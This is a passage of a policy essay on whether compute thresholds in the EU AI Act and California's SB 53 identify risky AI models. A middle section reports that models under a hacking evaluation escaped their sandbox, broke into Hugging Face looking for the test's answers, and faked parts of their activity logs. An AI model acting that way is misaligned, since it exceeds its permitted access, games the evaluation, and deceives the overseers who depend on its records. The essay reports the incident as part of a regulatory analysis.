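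Hooker points to precedents, including the American exemption for certain consumer loans, whose dollar limit rises with inflation, and the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income. Her proposal differs somewhat from both because an AI developer would need to know its obligations before training a model, when it can't yet know how the model will rank. A lender can look up this year's limit before making a loan, and falling below the poverty line creates no legal duties.

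An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose developers release 40 general-purpose models in a year, and the regulator examines the top tenth, or four models. It scores each model from 0 to 100 on dangerous abilities, compute and number of users. Five models stand out, and the other 35 score below 45 on all three measures.

| Model | Dangerous abilities | Compute | Users | Index, equal weights | Index, 80% on dangerous abilities |
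|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 60 | 78 | 83 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 70 | 77 | 79 |
| D | 50 | 88 | 98 | 79 | 59 |
| E | 88 | 40 | 20 | 49 | 76 |

If the index uses equal weights, the regulator examines A, B, C and D but misses E, a small model with the second-highest score for dangerous abilities. This is the kind of model Hooker worries about. If dangerous abilities make up 80% of the index, E replaces D. An index can therefore correct the weakness of compute only if the regulator gives most of the weight to tests of what models can do.

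Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can't get evaluation results until the model exists or measure its impact until people use it. The developer of E could not have known before training that it would face extra duties, and the developer of C could drop out of the top four if a competitor released a stronger model in December. A regulator could partly solve this by publishing last year's cutoff score as this year's threshold. Developers would then know the threshold before training, but still not their own score.

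A percentage threshold also depends on which models the regulator counts. If the regulator counted 40 models, the top tenth would be 4. If it also counted 960 minor variants of them, the top tenth would be 100, though the models would be no more dangerous. Hooker doesn't say which releases belong in the total.

The top tenth of models also doesn't always deserve scrutiny. If regulators rank weather models separately, they will examine the best of them every year even if none could hurt anyone. If half of all general-purpose models can help someone build a weapon, a top-tenth rule will leave most of those unexamined. Hooker complains that nobody justified the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations with evidence about risk, but she offers no such evidence for 5 or 10 percent. Her ranking is a good way to allocate a limited number of inspections, but not to find every dangerous model.

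The AI Act already combines a fixed number with something like Hooker's proposal. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its provider can use test results or forecasts to argue that it falls short of that level, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Before designating a model below the threshold, the Commission considers criteria that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, include benchmark results, training data size and number of users. This is close to a risk index without fixed weights. The number of operations mainly determines who has to make the case, which is the provider above the threshold and the Commission below it.

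## Do compute thresholds work as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler, whose 2024 paper defending compute thresholds is the main reply to Hooker, want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They think other evidence should then determine which safeguards those models need.

### Why defenders still prefer compute

Heim and Koessler concede much of what Hooker says about accuracy. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, citing Hooker.

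Accuracy can fall quickly along such a chain. If, for illustration, each step has a correlation of 0.8 and depends only on the step before it, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The step from capability to risk is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Supporters of compute thresholds still prefer compute because regulators can get the figure easily and early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so can protect the model from theft during training. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but cutting training compute without improving its methods produces a worse model.

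Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computation for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most startups.

They add that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. A developer whose model crosses the threshold might have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine what else it has to do. Most AI law shouldn't depend on compute. Rules on hiring software should address discrimination by that software, and copyright rules should apply to general-purpose models of any size.

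*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, also treats compute as a first filter, but Heim co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating can neglect real risks, and that early rules should aim to produce the evidence, for example by making developers register their models. This is a decent answer to Hooker's complaint that nobody justified the numbers, because a badly placed threshold does little harm to the developers above it if they only have to fill in a form.

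### Did Hooker misdescribe the laws?

Heim and Koessler also write that the essay "lacks nuance" about the features of compute and the purpose of thresholds, and that it describes the existing rules inaccurately.

It is largely fair to describe the EU's threshold as a first filter, because providers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. Neither the EU's Act nor the American executive order used training compute alone to decide whether a company could release a model.

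But Hooker objected mainly to using a fixed number to choose which models get scrutiny, and that is how Heim and Koessler use it. Her objection still applies even though they don't also use the number to choose safeguards.

Her description also fits the state laws that came after her essay better than it fits the EU's Act. California's SB 53 has no procedure for rebutting the threshold or for designating a model below it, and only the legislature can change the law's definition of a frontier model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters made concessions to its opponents by excluding models that do not meet the compute threshold, raising the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation.

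Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, for reasons close to Hooker's. He wrote that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The bill he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What a second test cannot fix

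A filter can select harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and later testing corrects only the first mistake. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and 30 models exceed the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The regulator tests those 30 and clears the 22 harmless ones, which didn't need testing. It never tests the 2 dangerous models below the threshold.

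In general, the share of dangerous models that such a system catches is

caught = s × t

where s is the share of dangerous models above the line and t is the share of those that the tests detect. With s at 0.8 and t at 0.9, the regulator catches 72%. Perfect tests would raise this to 80% and no further. If developers then learn to build dangerous models with less compute and s falls to 0.5, even perfect tests catch only half. The filter defence therefore answers the charge that compute is crude, but it can't answer the charge that it misses models.

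Heim and Koessler recognize that a threshold can miss dangerous models trained with little compute. They suggest that other laws will partly cover these models, and that regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve. They also expect that if the link between compute and risk weakens, it will do so gradually, giving regulators time to react.

Their precedents include the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The agency sets these screening levels cautiously, so that a site below them is very probably safe. An AI filter needs the same property, since it can tolerate many false alarms but few misses. By that reasoning, a regulator should combine a low threshold with light duties. California combines fairly light duties with a high threshold, which loses much of the benefit.

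### Frontier models below the line

Outsiders can rarely tell how many capable models a threshold misses, because developers keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), including his view that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

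The total appears to include post-training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says McCandlish confirmed this when asked. If so, Anthropic did not fall below the threshold by leaving reinforcement learning out of the count.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the American threshold still covers the company's most powerful systems but misses the tier below them. That would be a much milder failure than missing the whole frontier, but still serious, because SB 53 does not require a transparency report on the models in that tier.

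The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. Nesov, who follows these figures closely, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 models that he now thinks probably took less than 10^26. Cloud companies with access to the records could make more accurate estimates, but the advantage Heim and Koessler describe exists only where someone requires those companies to check.

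The link between pre-training loss and capability has also weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pre-training loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer can make a model considerably more capable while its pre-training loss stays the same.

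McCandlish's figures come from Anthropic alone and make it look good, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But disclosing them also exposes Anthropic to more regulation and gives competitors useful information, which makes the figures more credible. They are strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26 in 2026, but much weaker evidence against 10^25, because Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models.

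### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, and the models went looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

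California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It is unclear which threshold the official meant, and accounts of what went wrong differ. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold, while KQED blames the law's definition of a reportable incident.

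Under SB 53, the incident must involve a model above the compute threshold and count as a "critical safety incident". Most categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

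Nobody was reported hurt, so the only category that might have applied is deception. METR, a research organization that investigated the incident, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. METR published its findings about two weeks after the hearing. The emergency office nevertheless told Mission Local in September that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

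On the state's reading, the definition of an incident excluded the hack regardless of the models' training compute, so a lower threshold would not have changed the result. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so if he is right, the threshold was not what excluded the hack.

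The recommendations in California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would address either cause. They include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has also asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

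Other laws did apply to the incident. According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI had to report it under the EU's AI Act and did inform the European AI Office, but future incidents may fall outside the same rules. The EU has both a lower compute threshold and a different definition of an incident, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit relies on the kind of law that Heim and Koessler wanted to keep independent of compute.

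### Moving the line or replacing it

Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. This change is easy to make, still relies on a number known before training, and would give American law the same threshold as the EU's. But by most estimates of algorithmic progress, a tenfold cut would give the legislature only about one to three years before it faced the same problem again.

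David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while the richest companies could easily afford it. He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer a large training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that one would cost $7 million. It would cost a little over $3 million now if chips' computation per dollar has kept doubling every 2.1 years, the rate they cite. His comparison with the frontier looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26. If the duties fall only on large developers, as Anthropic proposes, most of the firms Sacks worries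 about would be exempt, but so would a small company with a dangerous model.

A capability threshold would trigger duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. It targets the danger itself and would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that to set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They consider risk a more principled measure than capability but too hard to estimate reliably.

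As with the risk index, test results come late, and testing every model would be expensive, so Heim and Koessler reject capability as a first filter. The Hugging Face incident points to another problem, because the models did their damage during a capability test. A duty that began when the results came in would have been too late, but a duty to secure the test environment could have applied from the start of training.

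Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. A company-based rule could require OpenAI to secure its internal testing regardless of how many operations it used to train each model. It would also cover several models working together, which are hard to regulate by counting operations for a single model, and regulators wouldn't have to argue over which modified version counts as a new model. But revenue alone can't identify AI developers, because many large companies, such as supermarkets, earn their revenue elsewhere. The legislature would still need some measure of serious AI work, perhaps research spending or total compute across all projects, and a small, efficient newcomer could stay below either threshold.

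California's November recommendations go further and would set baseline standards for every AI company, with independent testing throughout development. This removes the problem of missed models but makes Sacks's objection much stronger. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years.

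| Change to California's law | Covers frontier models trained with under 10^26 operations? | Makes a hack like Hugging Face's reportable? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 line for large developers | Yes, if they exceed 10^25 | No | Soon out of date |
| Capability threshold | Yes, once someone tests them | No | Duties start late |
| Company-based rule | Yes, at the companies it covers | No | Misses small newcomers |
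| Standards for every AI company | Yes | No | Costly for small firms |
| Wider definition of an incident | No | Yes, if the models are above the line | More reports to sort |

The table covers each change separately, but a legislature could combine them. The most useful addition to a lower threshold would be a power like the European Commission's to designate models below it. But a regulator can only designate models it knows about, so it needs some information on models well below the threshold. A short registration form is an easy way to get it.
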